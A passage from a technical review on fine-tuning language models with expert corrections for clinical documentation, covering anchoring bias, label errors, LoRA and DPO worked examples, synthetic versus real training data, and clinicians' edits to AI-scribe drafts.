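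For longer texts, the evidence is less favorable on time and more favorable on quality. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 21 physicians in an eye department in Kyoto either to write documents from scratch or to edit drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. Four withdrew for lack of time before they knew their group. The other 17 each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Both groups used templates.

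Writing a summary from scratch took about seven and a half minutes, and a referral a little under three. Editing a draft took 59 seconds less for summaries and 53 seconds more for referrals, but neither difference was statistically significant. For summaries, the results were compatible with anything from saving two and a half minutes to losing half a minute. A second analysis found both differences significant, but it wrongly treated documents by the same physician as independent.

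Eye specialists who did not know how each document had been produced rated it from 0 to 10:

| | Written from scratch | Edited draft | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Editing drafts had a statistically significant advantage over writing from scratch for referrals but not for summaries. Only one specialist rated each case, and the raters correctly identified summaries written from scratch 76% of the time, so their expectations may have influenced the scores.

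Editing improved the summaries by 1.8 points and the referrals by 2.7. Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals took longer because they vary more in style and fit a fixed template less well. A model may learn the most from the documents that needed the most work, if someone saves the edits. Hospitals could do this in routine care too.

### When the expert accepts the model's mistake

An expert who sees a suggested answer first may stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose the model in the breast pathology task puts 0 for invasive lobular carcinoma because the pathologist described it in unusual words. If the expert accepts the 0, fine-tuning makes the model more confident in the mistake. An uncertainty rule is then less likely to select similar reports, so the expert may never get another chance to correct it. If the team also made its test labels by correcting the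 same model's drafts, the mistake may count as correct.

Whether a draft helps depends on how many of its errors the reviewer catches. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) compared models with a research assistant who extracted data by hand from 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, each with 185 fields. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, was right on 86.0% of fields and the assistant on 98.4%, or about 26 wrong fields per report for the model and three for the assistant. To match the assistant's accuracy, someone reviewing the model's draft would have to catch about 23 of the 26 errors, or 89%, without changing any correct answer.

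The model and the assistant made different kinds of mistake. The model did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worst on fields with a fixed set of options (77.3%), where it had to interpret negation or match a term to the right category. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine but sometimes entered data wrongly, for example by failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields. A program can catch many formatting errors, but a wrong category is formatted like a correct one. Li and colleagues therefore propose that human reviewers concentrate on the fields that require interpretation. They also warn that a reviewer who expects occasional errors may miss the rare report in which a third of the fields are wrong.

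The drafting studies give some indirect reassurance. The Kyoto physicians improved the drafts considerably, so they were not simply approving them. Agreement between annotators did not rise when Markup showed them suggestions, as it might have if they had all accepted the same wrong ones. But neither result rules out anchoring on individual facts, since a highly rated letter can still contain a wrong dose that the physician overlooked.

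A second expert can check the first expert's work directly by labeling a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The important cases are those where the first expert kept the model's answer and the second gave a different one. A third reader can then decide whether the first expert accepted an error or the second made one.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a language model to judge whether generated texts gave a patient a sensitive diagnosis. A person then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's verdicts. Of the model's 51 positive verdicts, 19 were wrong, but it had missed no true positives. Because these errors were all false positives, an annotator reviewed every positive label that rested on symptoms alone, and reversed 890 of 1,084 labels on generated texts and 118 of 186 reference labels.

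Double reading, in which two experts judge the same case, detects anchoring only if at least one expert works without seeing the draft. For *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked an automated scorer's verdicts on 225 answers about cancer care, and both read the same 25 of them. They saw the scorer's verdict and the guideline's answer for each item, and judged only whether the verdict was appropriate. This allowed two people to cover 69 cancer types without being specialists in each. But if both accepted the same wrong verdict, their agreement would appear to confirm it.

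### Finding wrong labels

People also make mistakes when no model is involved. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, graduate students recorded details of brain scans from research papers with 94.2% accuracy, which several rounds of human review raised to 99.6%. The researchers found the remaining errors by checking each case where a language model gave a different answer. This check would miss any error the model also made, so the true accuracy may be a little lower.

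Reference labels in published medical datasets can be much worse. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. An automated audit flagged 279 of 1,047 test labels (26.6%) as likely errors, including labels that used the wrong facts from the note or combined the right facts incorrectly. A physician picked seven suspicious cases to review and agreed with the audit on all of them, but such a small, selective sample cannot establish the overall error rate.

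Fine-tuning projects can use the same idea to decide which training labels to recheck. In *From Zero-Shot to Bedside*, Chen, Zack and colleagues (2026) adapted open models to extract symptoms from the notes of patients with pancreatic cancer. Experts then reviewed the notes where the models' predictions consistently contradicted the original human label. These were only a small fraction of the notes, but they contained many real annotation errors, and correcting these errors improved the models. Adding machine-generated labels to the human ones, in balanced proportions, could also improve the models.

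It is efficient for an expert to reread only the notes where the models disagree with the human label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, and the models are right on 90% of notes regardless of whether the human label is. Their answers will differ from 45 of the wrong labels and 95 of the 950 correct ones. An expert who rereads those 140 notes will find 45 errors, compared with about seven in a random sample of the same size.

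This works only if the models and the annotators make different mistakes. If the annotators started from a model's drafts and accepted its errors, a similar model will miss those errors. A model trained on the wrong labels may also reproduce them, so it is safer to check each note with a model that was not trained on that note's label. The expert who settles a flagged case should read the note before seeing either answer, because seeing the model's answer first can also bias the expert's judgment.

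### When experts have good reasons to disagree

In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) distinguish annotation errors from plausible differences in judgment. They point out that active learning normally assumes that each case has one true label, that the expert supplies it without error, and that every case takes the same effort to label. But many clinical questions have no single true answer, and the nurses' timings show that some cases take longer to label than others.

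How much experts disagree depends on the task. Annotators who labelled negated findings in radiology reports reached a kappa of 0.96. For *PanCanBench* (2026), two oncology fellows graded answers to questions about pancreatic cancer and reached a kappa of 0.52. GPT-5's average agreement with the fellows was 0.53, about the same as their agreement with each other. When experts agree this little, a model that agrees more closely with one of them might only have learned that person's preferences.

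Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) asked an even more subjective question in *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*. Five clinicians read 300 intensive care notes and judged whether each note's writer thought the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, or gave no indication. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.19. All five agreed on only 32 notes, and at least four agreed on 110.

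Nagoor and colleagues took reference labels only from those 110 notes. This removes many doubtful labels, but it also makes the test easier. On physicians' notes, the models' accuracy was 82% where all five clinicians agreed and 76% where at least four did. It would probably be lower still on the other 190 notes, but it can't be measured there because the right answers are unknown.

Clinicians can agree on a label for different reasons. The clinicians also copied out the passages that had influenced them, and on the notes they labeled unanimously, the wording of those passages overlapped by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gruber and colleagues describe a way to use written reasons to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Annotators explain their labels, then judge in a second round whether the explanations are valid. A label without a valid explanation is probably a mistake,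 while conflicting labels that both have valid explanations suggest that the note is ambiguous.

If a disagreement comes from an unclear rule, such as how to classify oncocytoma, the team can settle the rule and relabel the affected cases. If the note itself is ambiguous, the team can train the model on the share of clinicians who chose each label. When three of five clinicians choose "improving", the target is a probability of 0.6 instead of 1. This preserves information that a majority vote would discard, but collecting five opinions on each of 300 notes takes as many readings as labeling 1,500 notes once.

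Active learning makes this problem more urgent, because an uncertainty rule tends to send ambiguous notes to the expert. If only one person labels each note, the model may learn that person's habits on the cases where colleagues would most often disagree.

### Who does the correcting

There is less direct evidence on how much clinical experience matters. In *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability* (Corso, Peppoloni and colleagues, 2025), ten experienced oncologists, eight residents and eight medical students wrote prompts for Llama 3.1 8B to extract the stage and spread of lung cancer from Italian records. The results from the experienced oncologists' prompts agreed with one another more consistently than those from the students' prompts. Adding worked examples appeared to make the students' results more consistent but slightly reduced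 agreement among the experienced oncologists' results.

Participants can agree on a wrong answer, and writing a prompt is a different skill from correcting a label. Still, the results suggest that less experienced annotators should see worked examples before they start. The neuroimaging project also shows that students can do the first pass if others review their work, leaving specialists more time for difficult cases.

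Specialists may not stay for the whole project. Nagoor and colleagues recruited 15 clinicians over two years, and ten quit despite being interested in the work. The clinicians had to complete a training course to gain access to the records, then read 300 whole notes alongside their clinical duties. The five who finished took eight weeks on average, and the whole annotation took about 15 months. The team had planned the 300 notes as a pilot, but they became the entire annotated set. Active learning also requires the experts to be available again after each round of training.

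## Turning corrections into changes in the model

Once the experts finish a batch, the team converts their corrections into training examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the corrected text, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the draft that the expert rejected. Because experts can correct few cases, some teams add labels from a larger model. This has worked better when the larger model labels real records than when it generates both the records and the labels.

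### From a corrected report to a training example

Take the breast pathology report in which the expert changed the 0 for invasive lobular carcinoma to a 1. The input, x, is the instruction followed by the report, and the target text, y, is the corrected set of answers. The training program splits both into tokens, runs the model over them and records the probability that the model gives each target token. The loss for this example is

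L_SFT = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the target tokens, so the model learns to fill in the answers and not to write pathology reports. Suppose the target has 40 tokens. The model gives 39 of them a probability of 0.99 each and the other, the expert's corrected digit "1", a probability of 0.2. Together, the 39 tokens add 0.39 to the loss, while the corrected digit adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training therefore changes the weights mainly to make that digit more likely. Once its probability reaches 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

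The training set should also include answers that the expert accepted. If a team trained only on reports where an expert had changed a 0 to a 1, the model could lower its loss by answering 1 more often, regardless of the report's content. In free text, the loss doesn't distinguish a corrected dose from a preferred greeting, so if the expert rewrites a whole letter, the model learns the expert's style along with the medical corrections.

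### What LoRA adds to the model

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, attached a pair of small matrices, A and B, to some of the model's frozen weight matrices. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W₀, the output with LoRA becomes

h = W₀a + (α/r)BAa

Training changes only B and A. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 8, then B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Their product is the same size as W₀, but training adjusts only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/256 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same rank and gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension.

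B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the base model. The constant α scales the addition, and according to Hu and colleagues, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. After training, the team can add the scaled product to W₀ so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can later subtract it to recover the base model.

The added matrices also take up little space. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues needed 35 megabytes for each task instead of 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A hospital can therefore keep one base model and a small file, called an adapter, for each task and each round of corrections. If the newest adapter makes the model worse, the hospital can return to the previous one.

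### Learning from the draft as well as the correction

A correction leaves two texts for the same record: the expert's version, y_w, and the model's draft, y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a loss that uses both. It compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy, π_ref, from before DPO began:

L_DPO = −ln σ(β[ln(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

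Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two copies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the expert's version by 2 nats and lowers that of the draft by 3, the bracket becomes 2 − (−3) = 5. With β set to 0.1, multiplying by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to −ln 0.622, or 0.474.

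A pair has less influence as the model learns it. In this example, its weight in the next update falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that without such weighting, the model's output could degenerate. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. If β were 0.5, the same changes would reduce the loss to 0.079 and the weight to 0.08, so the pair would hardly change the model further.

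Rafailov and colleagues assume that the frozen copy could plausibly have written both texts. This is true of the model's own draft but may not be true of the expert's version. They therefore recommend starting from a model that has already had SFT, or running SFT on the preferred texts if no such model exists. For clinical corrections, this means running SFT on the experts' versions, then DPO on the pairs.

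DPO can teach the model what to avoid. Suppose a draft summary states that a patient has diabetes when the record mentions only a test for it, and the expert deletes the sentence. SFT trains the model on the corrected summary, which lacks the sentence, but nothing marks the sentence as an error. DPO makes the draft that contains it less likely. It can also use rankings in which the better text is still too flawed to copy. DPO adds little for a yes-or-no field, because making the correct answer more likely already makes the other less likely.

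### When the pair teaches the wrong lesson

DPO rewards any consistent difference between the two texts. If clinicians shorten most drafts, the model can lower its loss by writing shorter letters, without learning a single correction of fact. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one stylistic feature identifies the preferred text:

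accuracy = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

Here p_c is the share of preferred texts with the feature, and p_r is the share of rejected texts with it. If 90% of corrected letters list the medication in bullet points but only 20% of drafts do, choosing the letter with bullet points is right 85% of the time. The derivation assumes that the two texts were written independently, but the result depends only on the two shares, so it also holds for edited drafts.

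In the main experiments by Curci and colleagues, one model wrote all the preferred answers and a smaller one wrote all the rejected answers. A correction project with one clinician and one drafting model has the same structure. In the experiments, a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold type, could distinguish preferred from rejected answers to maths problems. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

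DPO on such pairs helped little. It lowered the average benchmark score of one small model, OLMo2-1B, by 0.14 points, whereas training on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised it by 4.80 points. The judge may account for part of that difference, but when Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without a judge, three of the four models they trained still did better than with single pairs. A clinical team could try something similar by having several clinicians correct drafts from several models, though this experiment included no human edits.

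Correcting for length reduces the bias towards length but leaves other differences in style. Curci and colleagues had already made this correction by dividing each log-ratio in the loss by the number of tokens in its text. Such corrections can also go too far. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that one existing method removed 77% to 89% of the extra length DPO had added, but the model then preferred the shorter answer on pairs that differed in length.

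Lightly edited drafts cause trouble for the opposite reason, because the two texts are too similar. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between their changes in log-probability. If the expert's version falls by 1 nat and the draft falls by 6, the bracket is still 5 and the loss still falls to 0.474, even though the model has become less likely to write the expert's version. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that the probability can move to something much worse. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

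Razin and colleagues measured how similar the two texts in each pair were in the model's internal representations. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the damage more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. In medicine, though, a small edit, such as a changed dose, can be the most important one. A team that leaves those pairs out of DPO can still use the corrected versions for SFT. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead keeps similar pairs and multiplies the rejected text's term by a factor between 0 and 1, so training does less to lower the probability of wording the two texts share.

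### Choices in each round

When new corrections arrive, a team can continue training the current adapter or train a new one from the base model on every correction collected so far. Ash and Adams (2019) compared these options for image classifiers in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. A network trained on half the data and then on all of it reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, while one trained on all the data from the start reached 56.2%. Both fitted the training images equally well. The result is only indirect evidence for language models, because these networks started from random weights, whereas a new adapter builds on a pretrained base model.

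The evidence on forgetting also favors starting again. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six tasks in sequence. After five further updates, it had kept only 19.3% of its recall on the first task. With replay, where half of each update's task material came from earlier tasks, it kept 84.8%. But across all six tasks, replay did only about half as well as training on everything together. A model like those of Liu and colleagues takes one to three hours to train, so most teams can start again each time.

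Replaying a few old examples may not be enough. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), adapters trained repeatedly on the same texts were easily damaged by further training on something else. Putting two old examples in each batch of 32 reduced the damage in stress tests but did not prevent it. If a hospital has had to delete the old reports, the model might generate substitutes. This eliminated forgetting in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), but that model was tiny, and its tasks, such as adding and sorting digits, are far easier to imitate than medical records.

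Replay can also protect the base model's original abilities. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that approximate replay cut forgetting during LoRA training to about a third. Adding a light penalty cut it to less than a seventh, and the model learned the new task just as well.

The remaining choices are the mix of examples and the length of training. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Emory University trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, to label head CT reports by the age of any bleeding inside the skull: acute, subacute, chronic, or fresh bleeding on top of old. They used 500 reports for each label, although subacute and chronic bleeding are much rarer than acute.

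Balancing gives the model enough examples of a rare finding, but it also raises the probability the model assigns to that finding. Suppose a finding occurs in 2% of reports but in half of the training examples. For a report whose wording gives no evidence either way, the correct probability is 2%, but the model will have learned to predict 50%.

All the training reports at Emory described bleeding. The best fine-tuned model found all 40 acute cases in the test set but also raised about seven false alarms, and Mansuri and colleagues suggest that the lack of negative examples contributed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was not fine-tuned on these reports and got the same score on acute bleeding.

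The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Mansuri and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ with LoRA. *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data* (Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2026) used 1 × 10⁻⁴ with LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for BERT-type models. These values are only starting points and need to be tested on the development set for the task.

A model starts to memorise a small training set if it makes too many passes through it. One version of the Emory model could make up to 40 passes, but training stopped once the score on development reports had gone ten passes without improving. Decisions based on development scores are only as reliable as the development set. A model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher on 100 development reports than one trained on 2,000, but its macro-F1 on the test set was lower (0.812 versus 0.845).

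### Labels from a larger model

Mansuri and colleagues trained Gemma without having experts label the training reports. They tested all four combinations of two data sources and two training methods. GPT-4o either labelled 2,000 real reports, an approach called distillation, or wrote 2,000 synthetic reports, with three real ones as a guide each time. Gemma either learned to write yes or no for each label or was given an extra output layer, called a classification head, that produces a probability for each label. Three radiologists labelled the 100 test reports, 19 of which described no bleeding.

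| Model | Macro-F1 (95% interval) | Exact match | False alarms on 19 reports without bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.850 (0.778–0.911) | 86% | 0 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.667 (0.555–0.747) | 66% | 1 |
| Real reports, written answers | 0.845 (0.777–0.908) | 85% | 0 |
| Real reports, classification head | 0.792 (0.673–0.862) | 75% | 4 |
| Synthetic reports, written answers | 0.645 (0.523–0.729) | 58% | 2 |
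| Synthetic reports, classification head | 0.635 (0.480–0.739) | 54% | 8 |

The source of the reports mattered more than the training method. Using real reports instead of synthetic ones raised macro-F1 by 0.200 with written answers and 0.157 with the classification head. Among the models trained on real reports, written answers scored 0.054 higher than the classification head. The best model matched GPT-4o and cost about $6 to build, including $4.88 for the labels. Writing the synthetic reports would have cost about $33.

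The test set was small, with five positive reports for subacute bleeding and six for chronic, yet those two labels determine half of the macro-F1. Nearly three-quarters of the best model's macro-F1 gain over untrained Gemma came from the subacute label. Exact match, which gives rare labels no extra weight, also rose from 66% to 85%.

The evidence against synthetic reports is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Both models trained on 2,000 synthetic reports scored slightly below untrained Gemma, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mansuri and colleagues state that neither model beat the untrained one at any training size, yet they also report a score of 0.735, with a very wide interval (0.563 to 0.837), for the classification head trained on 1,000 synthetic reports. The safest reading is that the synthetic reports brought no reliable benefit.

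In matching GPT-4o, the Gemma models also learned its mistakes. On chronic bleeding, GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.48 and the best Gemma model 0.46, mostly because they confused old bleeding with other dark areas on the scan, such as old strokes. More labels from GPT-4o would probably contain the same errors. A team with limited expert time could accept GPT-4o's labels for the other categories and have its experts label the chronic cases.

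Kikuchi and colleagues found a similar gap between synthetic and real reports. They trained models to sort sentences from Japanese radiology reports into background, positive findings, negative findings and continuations, using only reports written by GPT-4.1 as training data. Accuracy was 94% to 95% on synthetic test reports but 78% to 81% on real ones from seven hospitals. The synthetic reports were 60% longer on average, and only 22% of their sentences described a positive finding, compared with 43% in the real reports. The models were still usually right when they marked a sentence as a positive finding, but they missed more than a quarter of the sentences that described one.

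Synthetic data did help in Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025), *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*. Llama 3.1 70B read 10,000 real discharge summaries and wrote more than 600,000 questions about them, with answers, supporting quotations and explanations. The team then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on this material:

| Test | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained | 70B teacher |
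|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generated questions, checked by people (accuracy) | 68% | 89% | 76% |
| 2,300 answers to questions based on a drug trial's entry criteria (balanced accuracy) | 84% | 94% | 89% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. In a third test, also on trial eligibility, the trained 8B model did better than the untrained one but worse than the 70B model.

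Both studies call their data synthetic, but in Woo and colleagues' study only the questions and answers were generated. The small model learned from notes written by clinicians, with their abbreviations and odd phrasing, whereas the synthetic models at Emory learned only from GPT-4o's imitations of reports. The two studies also differ in task and amount of data, so comparing them cannot prove that the use of real notes explains their results. The Emory experiment is stronger evidence because its two data sets were the same size and came from the same larger model.

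One likely reason a student can beat its teacher is that the teacher had an easier job when it wrote the training data than when it took the tests. It could choose a question that the note clearly answered, or deliberately ask about something the note left out, but in the tests it had to answer whatever question it was given. A version of the student trained without unanswerable questions always gave an answer, so it got every unanswerable yes-or-no question in the first test wrong. Leaving the quotations and explanations out of the training data also lowered performance, and on the third test the version trained without them did worse than the untrained model.

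Woo and colleagues found that the teacher model sometimes replaced a range such as 60–70% with one of its endpoints when generating questions, and that certain topics recurred often. For example, creatinine, a measure of kidney function, came up in 4% of the test questions. They chose an open model as the teacher partly because they believed that deploying a model trained on GPT-4's output would probably breach OpenAI's terms of use.

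Machine labels can also make a model worse if it is already better than the labeller. Shimizu, Hisada and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM Annotation for Adaptation of Clinical Information Extraction Models*, tried to adapt small, fine-tuned models to a new hospital without their original training data. They selected the texts with the highest entropy and had Llama-3.3-70B label them. This made the small models better at detecting negation but worse at marking medical terms. On 384 selected texts from one hospital, Llama's labels had an F1 of 49, while the small model's own answers had an F1 of 64.

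Shimizu and colleagues then had the larger model correct the small model's answers instead of labelling the texts itself, giving it the annotation guidelines and some examples. On the same hospital's texts, the F1 of the labels rose to 66. The small models' average F1 across eight datasets now improved from 72.5 to 78.4. Active learning with human labels reached 77.5, but used only 96 labels, compared with 384 from the larger model. Human labels were clearly better for recognising dates and times, a task with 56 categories. On one of the two datasets for that task, the larger model's corrections left the small model worse than before. Before relying on machine labels, a team can have an expert label a small sample of the selected cases and check whether the larger model beats the current one on them.

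## Learning from the edits clinicians make in routine care

Routine care already produces human corrections that require no extra expert time. Many clinicians use an ambient scribe, software that records a visit and has a language model draft the note. Models also draft discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. A clinician checks each draft before signing or sending it, so a hospital that stores the input, the draft and the final version can use them for SFT or DPO.

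Many of these edits make bad training examples, because the clinician may have added a fact the model could not have known or may only prefer a different style. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) trained three models on simulated clinician edits to discharge summaries. The models included more of what clinicians would write, but also made more statements that the patient's notes did not support. Removing the unsupported edits before training kept most of the gain and prevented most of the increase in unsupported statements.

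### What clinicians change and why

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with finished notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. (This appears to be the analysis of 200 notes mentioned in the introduction.) The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial scribes. Eight coders labelled 713 edited passages, and a passage could have more than one label:

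| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Everyday words or medical terms | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness and empathy | 3.1% |

In a typical medication edit, the clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg". Most of the edits concern medical content, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on them. But the table probably understates changes of style, because the coding scheme had no category for reordering or shortening text, which Guo and colleagues list among the five main patterns they saw. The coders' average kappa was also only 0.57. And because every note in the sample contained at least one edit, the study cannot show how often clinicians accept a draft unchanged.

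*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 users of Abridge's AI scribe about why they edit its notes. Twenty-six talked about making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned specialty-specific detail, and 25 mentioned billing and legal requirements. Only 17 mentioned correcting factual errors. These are counts of clinicians, so they do not show how common each kind of edit is.

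Some of the corrections they described would make good training examples. One draft attributed a transplant history to the patient that belonged to the patient's spouse, who was also in the room. A better model could have avoided this mistake by identifying who was speaking in the recording.

Other edits depend on information that nobody said aloud. When a patient points to a rash, the recording does not capture which arm it is on, so several clinicians had learned to say the location aloud for the scribe. Oncology clinicians explained that billing rules require them to document more detail about consent than they would naturally give a patient. A model trained on edits that add this detail could learn to document discussions that never took place.

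Legal caution also affects how clinicians word their edits. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of stating that the patient did not have it. A model trained on edits like this could learn to express uncertainty properly or to hedge everything.

Edits to patient messages raise similar problems. Poursoltan, Cao and colleagues studied them in *Physician Edits to AI-Drafted Patient Messages and Their Impact on Clinical Workload* (2026). Xi's summary, *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (2026), reports that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many. If a scheduling edit depends on a calendar the model never saw, the model needs access to the calendar, and more training will not help.

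Local practice is easier to teach because the same corrections apply repeatedly. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, and much of their editing adapted generic answers to Indian practice and local patients' expectations. Preferences can also conflict within one institution. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health workers in New York, found that physicians favored shorter drafts, while support staff favored more empathetic ones. A model trained on both groups' edits may learn a compromise that suits neither.

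A hospital can track editing automatically by measuring how much each final text differs from its draft. Garcia-Agundez, Zhou and colleagues explore this in *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (2026), using measures of difference in wording, meaning and clinical content. Jeong and colleagues call such measures coarse proxies because they do not identify what changed. If the measure is the number of characters changed, correcting a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg counts as a much smaller edit than moving a paragraph.

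### Cases nobody chose and drafts nobody changed

In routine care, the cases are whichever patients come in, rather than ones chosen by a selection rule. Rare findings appear at their natural rate, and a busy clinic may produce hundreds of nearly identical edits to follow-up notes. A team can remove some of the repetition by applying a coverage rule to the stored edits, but this cannot supply corrections to cases the clinic never saw.

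Clinicians also decide which drafts to use. In the New York study, they used 19.4% of the message drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages received no reply, so the unused drafts can't all be counted as rejections. The clinicians who did reply may have ignored the worst drafts and written their own replies. A dataset of edited drafts only would then leave out the model's biggest failures.

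An unedited draft is weak evidence that the model was right. *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation, points out that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing. It cites research in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8% but did not eliminate them. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) warns that clinicians may send patients low-quality passages without editing them.

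Time pressure may contribute. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), clinicians who kept at least a tenth of a drafted reply spent a median of 153 seconds on the whole message. That may be enough time to make the reply safe to send, but it leaves little time to correct everything that would matter in a training example.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts leave out something important, and clinicians notice and repair 60 of them. If they change nothing else, 40 of the 940 unedited drafts are incomplete, or about 4%. Although that rate is low, training on those 40 drafts makes the model more likely to repeat the omissions that clinicians tend to overlook. Dropping all unedited drafts would remove examples of answers that were already right, which the model also needs. A safer approach is to have someone check a random sample of unedited drafts against the recording before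 the team decides how far to trust the rest.

### Three questions about each edit

Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and Abridge looked for a way to separate useful edits from the others. They examined 30,000 de-identified visits from American institutions, covering more than 50 specialties, and focused on the clinician's assessment and plan in each note. They first split the differences between each original and edited text into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change made for a single reason, so correcting a drug name and switching to bullet points count as two edits, even in the same sentence.

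They then classified each edit along three axes:

| Axis | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Does the edit change the medical content? | "Antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" (clinical); prose becomes bullet points (non-clinical) |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Does the model's input support the change? | Adding a drug listed in earlier notes (grounded); adding a test result the model never received (ungrounded) |
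| Global or personal | Would most clinicians make it? | Correcting a diagnosis (global); writing "y.o." for "year old" (personal) |

The question about grounding applies only to clinical edits. These may correct a factual error, add missing information, remove unnecessary detail, make the wording more specific or change how certain it sounds. Personal edits are usually non-clinical, but some are clinical, as when a clinician prefers to leave out details that colleagues would keep.

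An ungrounded edit can be accurate and still do harm in training. Suppose a clinician adds "potassium 5.9 at discharge" from a result that arrived after the model wrote its draft. SFT would make those words more likely for a record that does not contain the result. The model cannot learn to predict the value, because nothing in its input indicates the value, but it can learn that summaries like this one usually include a potassium level, and it may then make one up for the next patient.

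Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 random encounters by hand and judged 80% to be true positives, which gives 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%. Because the check was so small, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 33% to 52%, and even 33% would be too high to ignore in a training project. The calculation also omits ungrounded edits in notes the tagger did not flag, which would raise the figure.

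### Simulated edits and an automatic tagger

No public dataset contains real clinician edits to AI drafts, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial one from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. They used 5,821 admissions and focused on the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. Three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each drafted this section from the earlier notes, except when the notes were too long for the model.

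GPT-5.5 then simulated a clinician's edits, using the summary a real clinician had written as a guide. It first changed the draft's medical content to match that summary, then changed the style. Any fact it added therefore came from a real summary, even if the fact did not appear in the earlier notes. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and found all of them reasonable.

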